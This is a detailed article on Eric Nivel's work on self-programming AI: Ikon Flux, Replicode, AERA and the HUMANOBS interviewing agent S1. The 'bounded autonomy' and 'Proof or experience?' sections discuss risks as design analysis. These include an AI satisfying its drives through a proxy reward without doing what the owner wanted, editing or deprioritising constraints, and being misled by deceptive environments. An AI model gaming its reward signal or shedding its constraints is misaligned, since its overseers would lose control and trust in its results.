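# Eric Nivel: Career and Research on Self-Programming AI, Replicode and AERA

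## Who is Eric Nivel, and how did the work in Reykjavik begin?

Eric Nivel is an artificial intelligence researcher who has published mostly on programs that write and revise other programs. Nivel worked at the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), Reykjavik University's AI laboratory. Nivel is also first author of a 2013 report on AERA, an architecture for machines that extend their own software within fixed limits. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, the project's website, credits the original idea and design to Nivel and Kristinn R. Thórisson, a co-founder of CADIA, in collaboration with researchers at several other European institutions.

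They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and carry out many kinds of task, including ones its designers did not foresee. They pursued it through self-programming, in which a system writes and revises its own programs while it runs. If a system's improvements to itself also help it make further improvements, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

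### The record up to 2013

No public source gives Nivel's education or early employment. The earliest date in the record is 1998, when development of Ikon Flux, the language and runtime system that preceded AERA, started, according to Nivel and Thórisson (2009) in *Self-Programming*. In 2005 a system built on Ikon Flux ran the stage for a play, *Roma Amor*. *Jean-Marc Musial*, a profile of the play's director by Le Fresnoy, a French art school where he had been a guest lecturer, calls Nivel and a colleague, Vincent Foucke, "R&D engineers" on the production. It names no employer for either.

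Nivel's first dated link to Iceland is a 2007 technical report, *Ikon Flux 2.0*, in Reykjavik University's computer science series. Nivel is its only author, which is the best evidence that Ikon Flux was mainly Nivel's work, though no source lists who wrote the earlier versions. There is no record of how Nivel came to the university.

The bibliographic listing *Eric Nivel* begins with two conference papers from 2008, one on turn-taking in spoken dialogue and one on methods for designing large AI architectures. Nivel is third author of both, after Thórisson and G. R. Jonsdottir. In June 2009 Nivel and Thórisson published the *Self-Programming* paper, with Nivel as corresponding author, in the proceedings of the second AGI conference. Nivel also lectured on the paper at the conference, and the same proceedings include a short companion paper with Thórisson as first author. Nivel co-edited a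 journal issue on self-programming, published in 2012.

Thórisson is also founding director of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a research institute that opened in Reykjavik in 2009 and worked with CADIA. Nivel's printed affiliations up to 2013 don't include IIIM. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), the AERA report, lists Nivel only at Reykjavik University and CADIA, and Thórisson at both of these and IIIM. A conference paper by Nivel and Thórisson from the same year gives the same affiliations. IIIM names Nivel among its director's collaborators on research that won a 2013 Kurzweil Award, a prize for work on AGI, but mentions no post for him at the institute.

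### What changed Thórisson's mind

Thórisson brought to the partnership a method he was already using, the Constructionist Design Methodology. Published in 2004, it was a way of building large AI systems by hand out of many modules that pass messages to one another. It grew out of Ymir, an earlier architecture of his. *Achieving Artificial General Intelligence Through Peewee Granularity*, the 2009 companion paper by Thórisson and Nivel, reports that a module typically had fewer than 100 lines of code, and that 50 to 80 modules cooperated to produce one recognisable behaviour, such as reaching for an object or taking a turn in conversation. Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO ran on an architecture of this kind.

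The 2008 turn-taking system dealt with knowing when the other speaker has finished and when to start, which people do in fractions of a second. It learned while it was running, which Thórisson and Nivel count as a success for the Ymir approach. But the learning changed only how existing modules behaved and interacted, and a programmer still had to write any module with a new function.

Thórisson tried to stretch the methodology past this limit and could not. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation, Thórisson attributed the realisation primarily to "my close collaboration with Eric Nivel". Thórisson soon extended the conclusion from this method to hand-building in general. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009) argued that manual construction had produced isolated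 solutions to fairly small problems and was unlikely to lead to AGI. Thórisson proposed replacing it with "constructivist" AI, defined as systems that develop from a small initial specification and direct their own growth.

Judging by the dates, Thórisson and Nivel seem to have divided the labour, though neither has described it that way. Thórisson had built large systems by hand and had a clear view of their limits. Nivel had a language for programs that write programs and one field test of it, both dating from before the earliest record of Nivel in Reykjavik.

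### A definition of autonomy

Nivel and Thórisson thought that most of the machines engineers called autonomous in 2009 were not truly autonomous. Their example is a Mars rover whose cameras pick up an alien waving its tentacles. People on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would carry on with its mission, and engineers would have to upload new software to change its plans. A machine like this selects and tunes goals and behaviours that programmers fixed in advance. Nivel and Thórisson wanted "structural autonomy", where the machine reconstructs its goals and behaviours by changing its own internal structure.

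One half of their definition, operational closure, comes from the biologist Francisco Varela, who described certain systems as networks of processes that continually regenerate the components they depend on. Nivel and Thórisson applied this idea to computers, where the components are programs, the processes are the execution of those programs, and the space in which they operate is the computer's memory. The function of a program is to produce or modify other programs. Planning then means writing a plan together with a program that enacts it, and learning means modifying existing programs to perform better.

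A system could do all of this without making progress. Living things have survival as a standard, but switching a computer off doesn't threaten it, so its standard has to come from a mission. The system therefore also needs the other half, semantic closure, in which models and goals steer the rewriting. Some models describe the system's current state, others describe rewriting steps that might reach a goal, and others set out how to measure progress. The loop is closed because the rewriting also produces these models. The definition also requires the system to be situated in an environment and to work in real time.

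A self-programming system cannot start from nothing, so Nivel and Thórisson assumed a hand-written "bootstrap segment" containing initial knowledge, drives, example behaviours and some programming skill.

They also had to explain why a machine's edits to itself could be trusted. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a stricter approach, the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Nivel and Thórisson argued that such a proof needs a complete set of axioms for the machine, including its hardware and operating system, which formal engineering was far from being able to supply. Hardware also changes quickly, and they estimated that the industrial standards that might define it take at least two decades to settle. They therefore gave up provable optimality and chose a system that would model its own parts from experience and correct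 the models when experience contradicted them.

That is a sensible trade for a machine that has to run on real computers, but a system that learns by experiment may detect an unjustified rewrite only after making it. A proof requirement would prevent that rewrite, provided the axioms are right. Schmidhuber became a co-author of the 2013 AERA report.

### How Ikon Flux works

Ikon Flux consists of a programming language and an "executive", which runs programs across a cluster of computers as if the computers shared a single memory. Nivel and Thórisson built a new language because a program cannot easily work out the purpose of code compiled from an ordinary one, and without that information it is unlikely to write a useful replacement.

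Programs in Ikon Flux are therefore very small and explicit. The language represents code as graphs of 64-byte fragments. Each program contains a pattern, which specifies the input it reacts to, and instructions for the code it will produce in response. Programs keep no internal state. Ikon Flux has no ready-made planner, long-term memory or attention mechanism, so either a programmer has to build these from the small pieces or the running programs have to produce them.

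A new object in memory might be a sensor reading or a program that another program has just written, since the language treats both as data. All programs run in parallel, and the executive compares their patterns with objects anywhere in the cluster. A pattern can match details deep inside an object's structure, and it can also match several related objects at once. When a pattern matches, its program adds new code to memory or changes the "control values" of objects already there.

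Those values control how long an object lasts (resilience), whether it can serve as input to programs (intensity), and whether it can run as a program itself (activation). A piece of code can therefore remain in memory, inactive, until another program raises its activation.

The executive also puts a record in memory each time a function starts. When the function ends, the executive adds another record with the running time, the resources used and the program that stopped the function, if there was one. These records are ordinary objects, so programs can match patterns against them, which is how the system observes its own operation.

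The system also needs a way to determine which objects should get higher values. For this, Nivel and Thórisson borrowed the idea of "pregnance" from the mathematician René Thom, who used the word for a global drive such as hunger or fear. In Ikon Flux, a pregnance is a pattern that picks out desirable states, for example any state in which hunger is weaker than it is now. The executive can then calculate an object's distance from satisfying the drive as the time taken by the shortest chain of rewrites leading from that object to a change in the drive's intensity. Programs can also rate objects by how much they contributed to an earlier success or failure, and these ratings feed back into the control values.

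Nivel and Thórisson use Pavlov's dog as the paper's illustration. Meat makes the dog salivate, and a bell regularly comes before the meat. Programs that look for recurring sequences detect the order bell, meat, salivation. Other programs turn that sequence into a new program that links the bell directly to salivation, and satisfying the hunger drive reinforces the new program. They present this as something Ikon Flux can typically implement, but report no experiment in which a system did it.

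Thórisson and Nivel give two arguments for making the modules so small. They argue first that a system can control the construction of its own processes only if its programs interact at a grain as fine as its smallest model, and if its models run much faster than the interactions they control. Their second argument is that using one kind of building block keeps the system's self-description manageable as it grows, because every new type of module would complicate that description. The second argument is better. For the first, they start from human-like response times of 250 to 500 milliseconds and suggest that modules may have to be no longer than a few processor cycles. But a quarter of a second is hundreds of millions of cycles on a computer of that period, and the two-page paper includes no calculation to account for the difference.

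Device drivers and low-level audio and video processing stay outside this scheme. They run on separate machines, hidden from the programs that do the rewriting, and are the only functions that act directly on the world.

### Loki on stage

The one field test that Nivel and Thórisson describe took place in a theatre. Musial and the dramaturge Virginie Di Ricci had assembled the play *Roma Amor* from Latin texts of the early Roman Empire. It had masked performers and a virtual set, and they wanted what Le Fresnoy calls "an artificially intelligent stage". The play premiered at the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, the science museum in Paris. France's innovation agency ANVAR and the Ministry of Culture supported the work with grants.

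The system, called Loki, ran on version 1.6 of Ikon Flux. Its task was to generate and carry out the stage control as the drama developed, using a wide variety of sensors and actuators. Loki took part in the full production period. In rehearsals it ran under supervision and adjusted its reactions to events and to the director's input, and in the live shows it ran unsupervised. Human behaviour varied and the script changed during the production, and the actors also adapted to Loki's actions. Loki ran for a total of 20 days and held about 300,000 objects on average, on a cluster of standard PCs with a real-time version of Linux.

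From this, Nivel and Thórisson concluded that the theory behind Ikon Flux can be implemented, and that systems built on it can adapt in real time over both short and long timescales and be reliable enough for a production lasting several weeks. They also say that money and time were so limited that "no formal evaluation could be conducted".

The conclusions are not equally well supported. The running system shows that Ikon Flux can be implemented. Reliability has some indirect support, since a theatre company is unlikely to keep a stage controller that often fails in front of an audience, but the paper contains no count of faults. Adaptation is the most important claim for self-programming and has the least evidence. Nivel and Thórisson do not report how much of Loki's behaviour came from code it had written itself and how much from the bootstrap segment, nor do they compare it with a conventional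 control program, which can also respond to actors if it is well written and has good sensors.

They measured speed and found that, under constant load, rewriting got faster as they added processors, but the network between the machines severely limited how much load the cluster could take. Version 2.0 was meant to address this by using faster connections and multi-core processors.

The programmers prevented Loki from rewriting a significant part of its bootstrap segment, notably the internal drives and the "architectural" code, whose job was to spot useful structures forming among the small programs and build them into larger ones. Nivel and Thórisson acknowledge that doing this in a general and deterministic way was still an unsolved problem. They define a closed system as one that produces the models that steer it, so Loki only partly met this definition. They describe the restriction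 as belonging to "this stage of development" and do not present it as a safety measure. In AERA, limits on what the system may rewrite became a deliberate part of the design.

### The journal issue on self-programming

Other researchers were working on the same problem by different means. IIIM's *AGI-11 Workshop*, the programme of a half-day meeting in August 2011, lists seven papers and many questions for discussion, including whether a system should modify its own source code or only its data, and whether its designers can predict what it will do. Three of the speakers, Pei Wang, Wojciech Skaba and Sergio Pissanetzky, later wrote for the 2012 special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, as did Frank van der Velde. Thórisson, Nivel and Ricardo Sanz of the Technical University of Madrid edited the issue, according to the version of Skaba's article posted in 2018, *The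 AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, which is about a control program for a humanoid robot.

Wang joined the three editors in writing the introduction, *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) define self-programming more modestly than the 2009 paper had. Designers supply the principles by which a system creates programs, and the system works out the details at runtime, from experience. They distinguish levels of self-programming by depth. A level-one system combines a fixed set of basic actions into new programs, a level-two system can also create new basic actions, and a level-three system can change the principles behind both. Greater depth makes the system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse. They acknowledge that self-programming guarantees nothing, and that without strong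 principles to guide it, such a system is worse off than a conventional one because it has more ways to go wrong.

The editorial lists Ikon Flux under the label "autocatalysis", a chemistry term for a reaction whose products speed it up. It compares Ikon Flux with six other approaches, including reinforcement learning and genetic programming. Unlike several of those, Ikon Flux assumes limited time and memory from the start, and its programs can serve as building blocks for further programs. Its learning may never settle on a final answer. The goals it derives from its original ones "may become logically independent" of them, so a sub-goal adopted to serve the designers' purpose could persist after it stopped doing so. The editorial lists this among several design properties and does not discuss it as a risk.

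## How do the Replicode language and the AERA architecture work?

AERA is a design for controllers, the software that runs a machine such as a robot, a car or a power grid. Engineers normally write a controller for an environment they can describe in advance. Nivel and colleagues wanted one for environments that are too complex or changeable to describe completely. Such a controller never has all the knowledge it needs, and has limited time, memory and processing power for each decision. They took this assumption from Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as adapting under these shortages, and they accept that it rules out optimal behaviour. They also restrict AERA to missions that do not require strict determinism, since a system that keeps learning may act differently the next time it meets the same situation. This is a serious restriction for cars and power grids, because designers of real-time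 controllers usually want proof in advance that every task will run on time.

AERA stands for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. "Autocatalytic" corresponds to operational closure in the 2009 definition of autonomy. "Reflective" means that the system can observe its own structure and operation well enough to analyse and change them, which semantic closure requires. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes only from its own operation and goals. An operator cannot control such a system directly and can only give it instructions, which it weighs against its current knowledge.

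### A language that programs can write

In *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*, Nivel and Thórisson give much the same reason for Replicode as for Ikon Flux. They add that getting a machine to program itself in an ordinary programming language would require solving the problem of AI first. Replicode has so few constructs, and its programs are so small, that a fairly simple process can assemble working code.

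The language specification, *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013), credits contributions from Nathaniel Thurston and Yngvi Bjornsson. Replicode has no explicit loops and no "and" or "or" operators. Instead of using "and", a programmer lists several patterns that must all match, and instead of using "or", writes a separate program for each case. All programs run in parallel, except when one needs another's output and must run after it.

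Much of this comes from Ikon Flux, including using small pattern-matching programs, treating code as data and automatically recording whatever runs. The most visible addition is a set of built-in objects for reasoning (facts, goals, predictions and models), which the executive processes by fixed rules.

Nivel and Thórisson wrote in 2013 that tests on pilot systems had shown that Replicode met all their requirements. But the project's own web page, OpenAERA's *Replicode*, describes the language as the work of a very small team and as not fully implemented or explored.

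### From a fact to a command

The simplest piece of knowledge in AERA is a fact. It contains an observation, such as the colour of an object, along with a likelihood between 0 and 1 and the time interval, in microseconds, during which the system treats the observation as true. A counter-fact records that something was not observed. The system can store contradictory facts.

A model links two patterns as cause and effect. In the Replicode specification's example of lifting a hand, the pattern on the left is a command to lift the hand by some distance, and the pattern on the right is the hand's position a moment later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hand is at a height of 10 centimetres. When the system issues a command to lift it by 5, the executive runs the model forward, adds the two numbers and predicts a height of 15. If the goal is to raise the hand to 15, the executive runs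 the same model backward, subtracts 10 from 15 and produces the sub-goal of lifting by 5, which goes to the motor as a command. A separate model supplies the hand's current position and controls whether the lifting model may run.

Nivel and Thórisson used one structure for both prediction and planning because the system can check predictions against experience more reliably than plans. A plan can fail because of a bad choice among sub-goals even when the underlying knowledge is right, so the system would have no good way of checking separate rules for planning.

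Models form a hierarchy wherever the output of one matches a pattern in another. Predictions travel up the hierarchy from the sensors, and goals travel down from the drives, which are the top-level goals and constraints that the designers set. Before committing to a sub-goal, the system simulates the consequences of achieving it. If a more valuable goal would fail in the simulation, the system looks for another way.

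### How models come and go

With each prediction or goal, the system creates a monitor to check the outcome at the deadline and a "pattern extractor" to store inputs in the meantime. It builds new models only when surprised, either because a prediction failed or because a goal succeeded and no model had predicted it. (The Replicode specification adds a third case, an unexpected change of state.)

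In Nivel and colleagues' design, after an unexpected success, the extractor sets aside inputs that existing models have already used. It treats each remaining input as a possible cause and replaces its specific values with variables. The result becomes the left-hand pattern of a new model, and the success becomes the right-hand pattern. The extractor combines inputs that overlap in time into a single composite pattern. It follows a similar procedure after a failed prediction, but the new model blocks the one that failed whenever the suspected cause recurs. Any numerical relation between the two patterns must be linear, for example a new position that equals the old one plus speed multiplied by time.

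The underlying rule is that whatever comes first is a candidate cause of what follows. That is weak evidence of causation. In pilot tests, Nivel and Thórisson found that the rule identified some real causes and also produced many faulty models. So AERA depends heavily on how well it weeds out the bad ones, which it does by scoring each model:

Reliability = correct predictions / (total predictions + 1)

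The extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score of models with few attempts. A model right once in one attempt scores 1/2, and one right nine times out of nine scores 9/10. The Replicode documents use a success rate without the extra 1, so a model can get a perfect score from one lucky guess.

If a model's reliability score drops below a threshold, the system stops acting on the model's predictions but keeps checking them, so the model can recover. If the score drops below a second, lower threshold, the system deletes the model. The score changes slowly when a model has a long record. After 1,000 correct predictions in a row, a model would need 1,000 failures to fall below 1/2. Nivel and colleagues therefore use a version of the score based on a fixed number of cases to decide when the system stops or resumes acting on a model's predictions.

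### Which bus goes to the university?

Nivel and colleagues illustrate learning with a system that needs to get to Reykjavik University. Under its general model, any bus of colour C, line number N and licence plate L will go there. The system tries the model on four buses, and after each one it adds a condition on when the model applies.

| Bus | Reached the university? | Condition added |
|---|---|---|
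| Yellow, line 19, SX445 | Yes | Use the model for this exact bus |
| Yellow, line 19, KH203 | Yes | Use it for any yellow bus on line 19 |
| Yellow, line 14, PK238 | No | Do not use it for this exact bus |
| Yellow, line 15, UH714 | No | Do not use it for any yellow bus |

The system generalises by comparing cases. The two successful buses differ only in their plates, so it replaces the plate with a variable. The two failures differ in plate and line number, so it replaces both with variables. This second condition is too broad because it also covers line 19, so the system adds another model to block it there.

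After two successes, the line 19 condition has a reliability of 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. After the two failures, Nivel and colleagues recalculate it as 2/(4 + 1), or 2/5, the same score as the condition against all yellow buses.

The drop to 2/5 is odd because neither of the failed buses was on line 19, so the condition made no wrong prediction. Under the general definition of reliability, its score should have stayed at 2/3. Nivel and colleagues get 2/5 by counting every bus on which the system tried the general model, and they do not comment on the difference. Taken literally, this method would lower the score of a correct rule about one line each time a bus on another line went elsewhere.

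In the last step of the example, the system stops looking for plates because the plate is now a variable in the line 19 condition. The general model still requires a plate, so it cannot run, but the system reaches the university anyway. This unexpected success leads to a new model that includes only colour and line number. The system now has one model to run instead of four, and the new one needs fewer inputs.

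### Deciding what to compute first

Whenever an input matches a program, the executive creates a job, and there are usually more jobs than the computer can run. Like Ikon Flux, AERA has no separate module for attention. It gives every job a priority, updates the priorities frequently and runs the highest-priority jobs first. It eventually cancels jobs that are repeatedly passed over.

The calculation starts with likelihood, which is 1 for direct sensor readings. The likelihood of a prediction is the product of the reliabilities of the models in the chain that led to it, so three models with a reliability of 0.9 each give about 0.73. This product would be a true probability only if the models' errors were independent, and Nivel and Thórisson state that the corresponding value in Replicode "is not a probability". It is more useful for ranking predictions, where it favours short chains of reliable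 models.

The other formulas are:

Urgency = 1 − (time left for this input) / (longest time left for any input + U)

Expected value = urgency × likelihood

Priority = expected value of the input × utility of the model

U is a positive constant that keeps the least urgent input from scoring zero. The system also lowers a goal's expected value if it predicts that the desired state will come about by other means.

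A job's utility connects prediction with planning. To calculate it for a job that makes a prediction, the system takes the expected value of the most valuable unachieved goal that the model has produced, and divides it by the highest such value for any model. Models that are relevant to current goals therefore make their predictions first. For a job that produces a sub-goal, the system does the same calculation with the model's predictions.

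This example uses invented numbers to calculate one job's priority. The input is a prediction from a chain of two models with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The input has 2 seconds left, the longest time left for any input is 9 seconds, and U is 1 second, so its urgency is 1 − 2/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Its expected value is 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. The best unachieved goal of the model that would process the input is worth 0.3, and the highest such value for any model is 0.6, so the model's utility is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The job's priority is therefore 0.5 × 0.576 = 0.288. One second later, if nothing else changes, the urgency rises to 1 − 1/(8 + 1) ≈ 0.89 and the priority to 0.32.

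The published urgency formula contains a slip. Once a deadline passes, the time left is zero and the formula gives an urgency of 1, the maximum. But Nivel and colleagues write that the urgency of an expired goal becomes zero, which is how old jobs drop out. Presumably the software treats expired inputs as a special case.

### What "bounded autonomy" protects

An AERA system starts from a seed of hand-written drives, models and categories, its counterpart to the bootstrap segment in Ikon Flux. Everything it learns after that is subject to what Nivel and colleagues call bounded autonomy. Its mission sets goals and also constrains what it may do, its architecture limits what it may rewrite, and it can only use the knowledge, time, memory and computing power it has.

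AERA is not allowed to rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues exclude this part because a system that could edit its drives might remove a constraint that stood in its way. The executive is also fixed, including its procedures for building, testing and scheduling models. AERA can therefore rewrite its knowledge but not its method of learning. Its self-improvement is recursive in the sense that better models direct attention to more relevant inputs, which improves later learning. This falls short of the deepest level in the 2012 editorial on self-programming, where a system also changes the principles by which it creates programs.

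The rule protecting the drives stops a system from changing its stated purpose, but it does not ensure that the system fulfills that purpose. No sensor can detect whether a system has satisfied a drive like "keep operating successfully", so the designers write top-level models that link each drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. For S1, the agent that later learned to conduct interviews, "pleasing the interviewer" meant that the interviewer said "thank you" or asked another question. The system then looks for ways to bring about the observable event. If it found a way to get the reward without doing what the owner wanted, its predictions would come true and the drive would register as satisfied, even though its motivations had not changed. Nivel and colleagues do not discuss this case. To prevent it, the designers would have to find an observable event that can occur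 only when the system has fulfilled its purpose.

The system can also change the priority of its drives. In Nivel and Thórisson's design, it can ignore its least important drives when resources run dangerously low, if it has the knowledge to do so, which it may have learned. The AERA report likewise lists lowering the priority of some drives as a response to overload. But drives can encode constraints as well as goals, so a low-priority constraint could be ignored in an emergency. Designers can reduce this risk by giving constraints high priorities, but neither document requires it.

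A new system's limited resources offer some protection. Bieger and colleagues (2015) argue that researchers can study general AI responsibly in the lab because a new system is "essentially a 'baby'", with little knowledge and an upbringing the researchers control. AERA is meant to keep learning after it leaves the lab, so this protection should weaken as the system gets better at its job.

### Proof or experience?

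The Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003), starts with one program that acts on the environment and another that searches for rewrites of the machine's code and proofs that they are useful. Its axioms describe the machine itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures future success. The machine rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

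The proof must also show that rewriting the code now is better than waiting, because a machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's initial axioms and resources. He acknowledges that the machine must pass up any improvement it cannot prove useful within its limits of time and memory.

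In the AERA report, Nivel and colleagues concede that the Gödel machine may have the wider scope but note that nobody had built one. They doubt that anyone could find worthwhile rewrites by searching for proofs, since the search would need either extraordinary foresight from the programmer or an impractical amount of computation. The proof would also have to show that all later rewrites remained beneficial by the original standard. A later grant summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, adds that a machine that relies on proof would gradually lose trust in its future versions, because Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

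AERA derives candidate changes directly from surprises and learns whether they are good by using them. Steunebrink (2017), who also co-wrote the AERA report, later summarised the approach in a talk, saying that changes should be small, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible. He called the result a backward-looking "proof" of self-improvement.

Nivel and colleagues claim that AERA "doesn't need shielding against destructive rewriting". They argue that adding a model is safe because a new model starts with low reliability and has little influence until it has proved reliable. They also consider removing a model safe, because the system does so only after bad results and better candidates immediately take its place.

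The argument about additions works well for familiar situations, where established models rank above new ones. In an unfamiliar situation there may be no established model, so the system could act on a guess.

The argument about removals conflicts with AERA's garbage collector, which deletes the models that have gone unused for longest. It could delete a model for a rare emergency even if that model had never failed. The Replicode specification protects models with long, successful records from deletion for poor performance, but a model for rare events is unlikely to build up such a record.

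Reliability also measures only whether a model's predictions come true. If a robot learns that cutting across a busy road gets it to its destination sooner, that model is correct, and its score rises with every successful crossing. The scoring protects the system's competence, but the designers would need to include a suitable constraint among the robot's drives to keep it off the road.

Nivel and colleagues concede that if the system gets too little input, for example because its environment is deceptive or hostile, its rewrites "would be useless". This is one reason they proposed adding curiosity, so that the system would actively look for missing knowledge.

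Curiosity should help when inputs are scarce, but it is less clear that it would help against deception, and "useless" seems too mild a word for what deception could do to the system. Someone could make a bad model's predictions come true, raising its reliability until the system depended on it, and further experiments in the same environment might only confirm the error. Proof does not remove this danger either. Steunebrink told the Future of Life Institute that designers cannot foresee every environment a machine will encounter, and that a proof that holds in the environment they described may not apply in others.

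## What did the HUMANOBS project build, and what did its system learn?

AERA came out of HUMANOBS, a European Union project whose full name was "Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation". According to CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds, the project aimed to build a virtual television host that could run a 10-minute programme and interview people through speech and gesture. The host would learn its skills by watching humans, and by the end of the project those skills were meant to be "comparable to an average human television show host". The project's reason for using learning was that programming such skills by hand could take decades of person-years.

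Reykjavik University coordinated the work, with Thórisson as the contact. CORDIS lists EU contributions that add up to €2,025,000, of which €606,410 went to Reykjavik. The rest went to Italy's National Research Council, the Technical University of Madrid, the University of Palermo, the Swiss university SUPSI and Communicative Machines, an Edinburgh company. A copy of the EU's project data, *HUMANOBS*, lists a total cost of about €3.1 million and dates of 1 January 2009 to 30 June 2012. The project page at USI, another Swiss university, also titled *HUMANOBS*, gives an end date in January 2012, after exactly three years, so the last six months may have been an extension.

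Nivel is first author of the project's main document on the architecture, of the 2013 AERA report and of a 2014 conference paper on the same experiments. This suggests that Nivel had a leading part in the design, which would fit Nivel's earlier work on Ikon Flux. But none of the three gives Nivel a title in the project or separates Nivel's contribution from those of about a dozen co-authors. IIIM's *Humanobs and Kristinn R. Thórisson in Landinn* names Thórisson as leader of the research group.

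### The prototype before S1

*Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier prototype, which helps show what S1 added. The prototype first learned to use its hands by "motor babbling", or trying random movements. It then watched an interviewer tell an interviewee to move objects around on a table. Its top-level goal was for the interviewer to thank the interviewee, and it learned that this happened when the interviewee adopted the goal the interviewer had set. When it took the interviewee's place, it followed the interviewer's instructions.

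Nivel and colleagues call this "goal-driven learning by observation" and distinguish it from mimicry. The prototype adopted the interviewee's goal because doing so served its own goal.

The prototype could not learn words, however. Programmers wrote the code that turned sentences into goals and goals back into sentences. To make that code work, they also had to rewrite by hand some of what the prototype had already learned. The prototype learned 16 of its 21 models and states (76%) if the rewritten ones count as learned, and 8 (38%) if they don't. Both counts leave out the language-processing programs. Nivel and colleagues concede that the need to parse speech greatly reduced the engineering benefit they had hoped for.

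### What S1 received and what it already knew

For the S1 experiments, two people sat at separate screens, and each saw the other as an avatar across a virtual desk with objects on it. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and microphones picked up their speech. S1 received all of this as data in real time:

- the position and orientation of each labelled part of the avatars' bodies
- words from a Microsoft speech recogniser, with times accurate to about a tenth of a second
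- the pitch of the speech and the boundaries between sound and silence, from a prosody analyser that Nivel and Thórisson had written in 2008

After watching for some time, S1 took over one of the avatars and continued the interaction with the remaining human, as either interviewer or interviewee.

S1 did not have to interpret raw sound or images, and it received words as ready-made units. In the second experiment, a filter also removed anything outside a list of 100 permitted words, because the speech recogniser kept outputting words nobody had said.

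The seed contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at) and models of their effects. It also contained a few categories, such as object type, colour, speech and each participant's role, and a handful of top-level goals, including "pleasing the interviewer". For the second experiment, the designers added models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. They supplied no grammar or list of permissible sentences.

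In one respect, S1 started with more than the prototype, which had learned the effects of its hand commands by babbling. S1 got comparable knowledge in its seed, because babbling relied on goals that the designers injected manually at chosen moments, and they did not allow that in the final tests.

S1 worked out how to conduct an interview, but its designers had already specified in the seed what success in each role looked like. The institutions' publicity left out the seed. Reykjavik University's *Virtual robot takes television interview* says that S1 had no prior information on how to perform the work, and IIIM's *Dr. Kristinn R. Thorisson and colleagues receive “Outstanding Paper” award* (2014) describes the learning as "entirely without guidance or supervision".

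### Two experiments

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the interviewee to pick up red and blue cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. The interviewee obeyed without speaking. In the second, the pair discussed six objects, including a glass bottle, a newspaper and an aluminium can. The interviewer asked what they were made of and about the costs, benefits and methods of recycling them. The interviewee gave answers such as "Glass is made by melting together several minerals."

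The figures below come from the AERA report and from *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a paper that Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues presented in Lisbon in July 2014.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving blocks on request | Interview about recycling |
| Vocabulary | 13 words | 100 words |
| Time S1 spent observing | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
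| Video of S1 used for evaluation | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

The seed specified how S1 could move an object with its own hand. In the first experiment, S1 learned that it could also get an object moved by asking someone. It learned that a hand has to grab an object before moving it, and that people point when they say "there".

S1 learned to interpret the word "it" as the object with the highest priority in its scheduler. When the interviewer has just asked for a cube, the next step towards the reward is to put that cube somewhere, so the cube is both the focus of S1's processing and what the interviewer means by "it". This worked in a game about one block at a time, but it would presumably work less well in a conversation where the speaker and the listener are thinking about different things.

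In the second experiment, S1 learned to put words in the right order and to match answers to questions. It also learned to point at or pick up an object while talking about it, to take turns without long gaps, and to complete the interview.

Nivel and colleagues conclude that S1 learned the syntax, semantics and pragmatics of these sentences (roughly their grammar, meaning and use in context). The claim about meaning goes furthest beyond the evidence. S1's only source of facts about recycling was what it had heard the two humans say. Nivel and colleagues write that S1 built its sentences from generalised models, but they report no test with questions that it had not heard in the observation sessions. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether S1 understood the questions or had only learned which answer usually followed each one.

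The best evidence that S1 did more than replay what it had seen comes from a variation on the second experiment, in which the interview had a time limit. S1 had watched the interviewer interrupt the interviewee as the limit approached. When S1 conducted the interview, the human deliberately gave unusually long answers to the first questions, which S1 had never seen. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and that its goals would fail, so it interrupted. AERA's designers would hope for this result, since a prediction about time changed the plan. But Nivel and colleagues describe it in only one paragraph and don't report how many trials they ran or when S1 interrupted.

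### How much does "no errors" tell us?

S1 watched two of the system's developers, who improvised within a set of target behaviours and tried not to make mistakes. One of them then served as S1's partner in the tests. Nivel and colleagues argue that S1's skills should carry over to a wider audience because neither developer was a trained actor or followed a script. That is possible, but they could have tested it by pairing S1 with a stranger. They acknowledge in the conference paper that S1 did not have to cope with incorrect language, and that doing so would have taken it well over 20 hours.

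The error count also depends on when observation stopped. In the second experiment, according to the conference paper, S1 watched until it could perform either role without mistakes, so its score of zero partly reflects the condition for ending the training. The videos recorded afterwards do test what it learned, but only briefly. The humans averaged about 400 turns an hour, so 15 minutes would hold about 100 turns. A system that got 3% of its turns wrong would make no errors in 100 turns about one time in twenty. The AERA report mentions recordings of "tens of minutes each", which would make the result somewhat stronger. Nivel and colleagues found no errors when they inspected the videos, but they do not mention independent judges.

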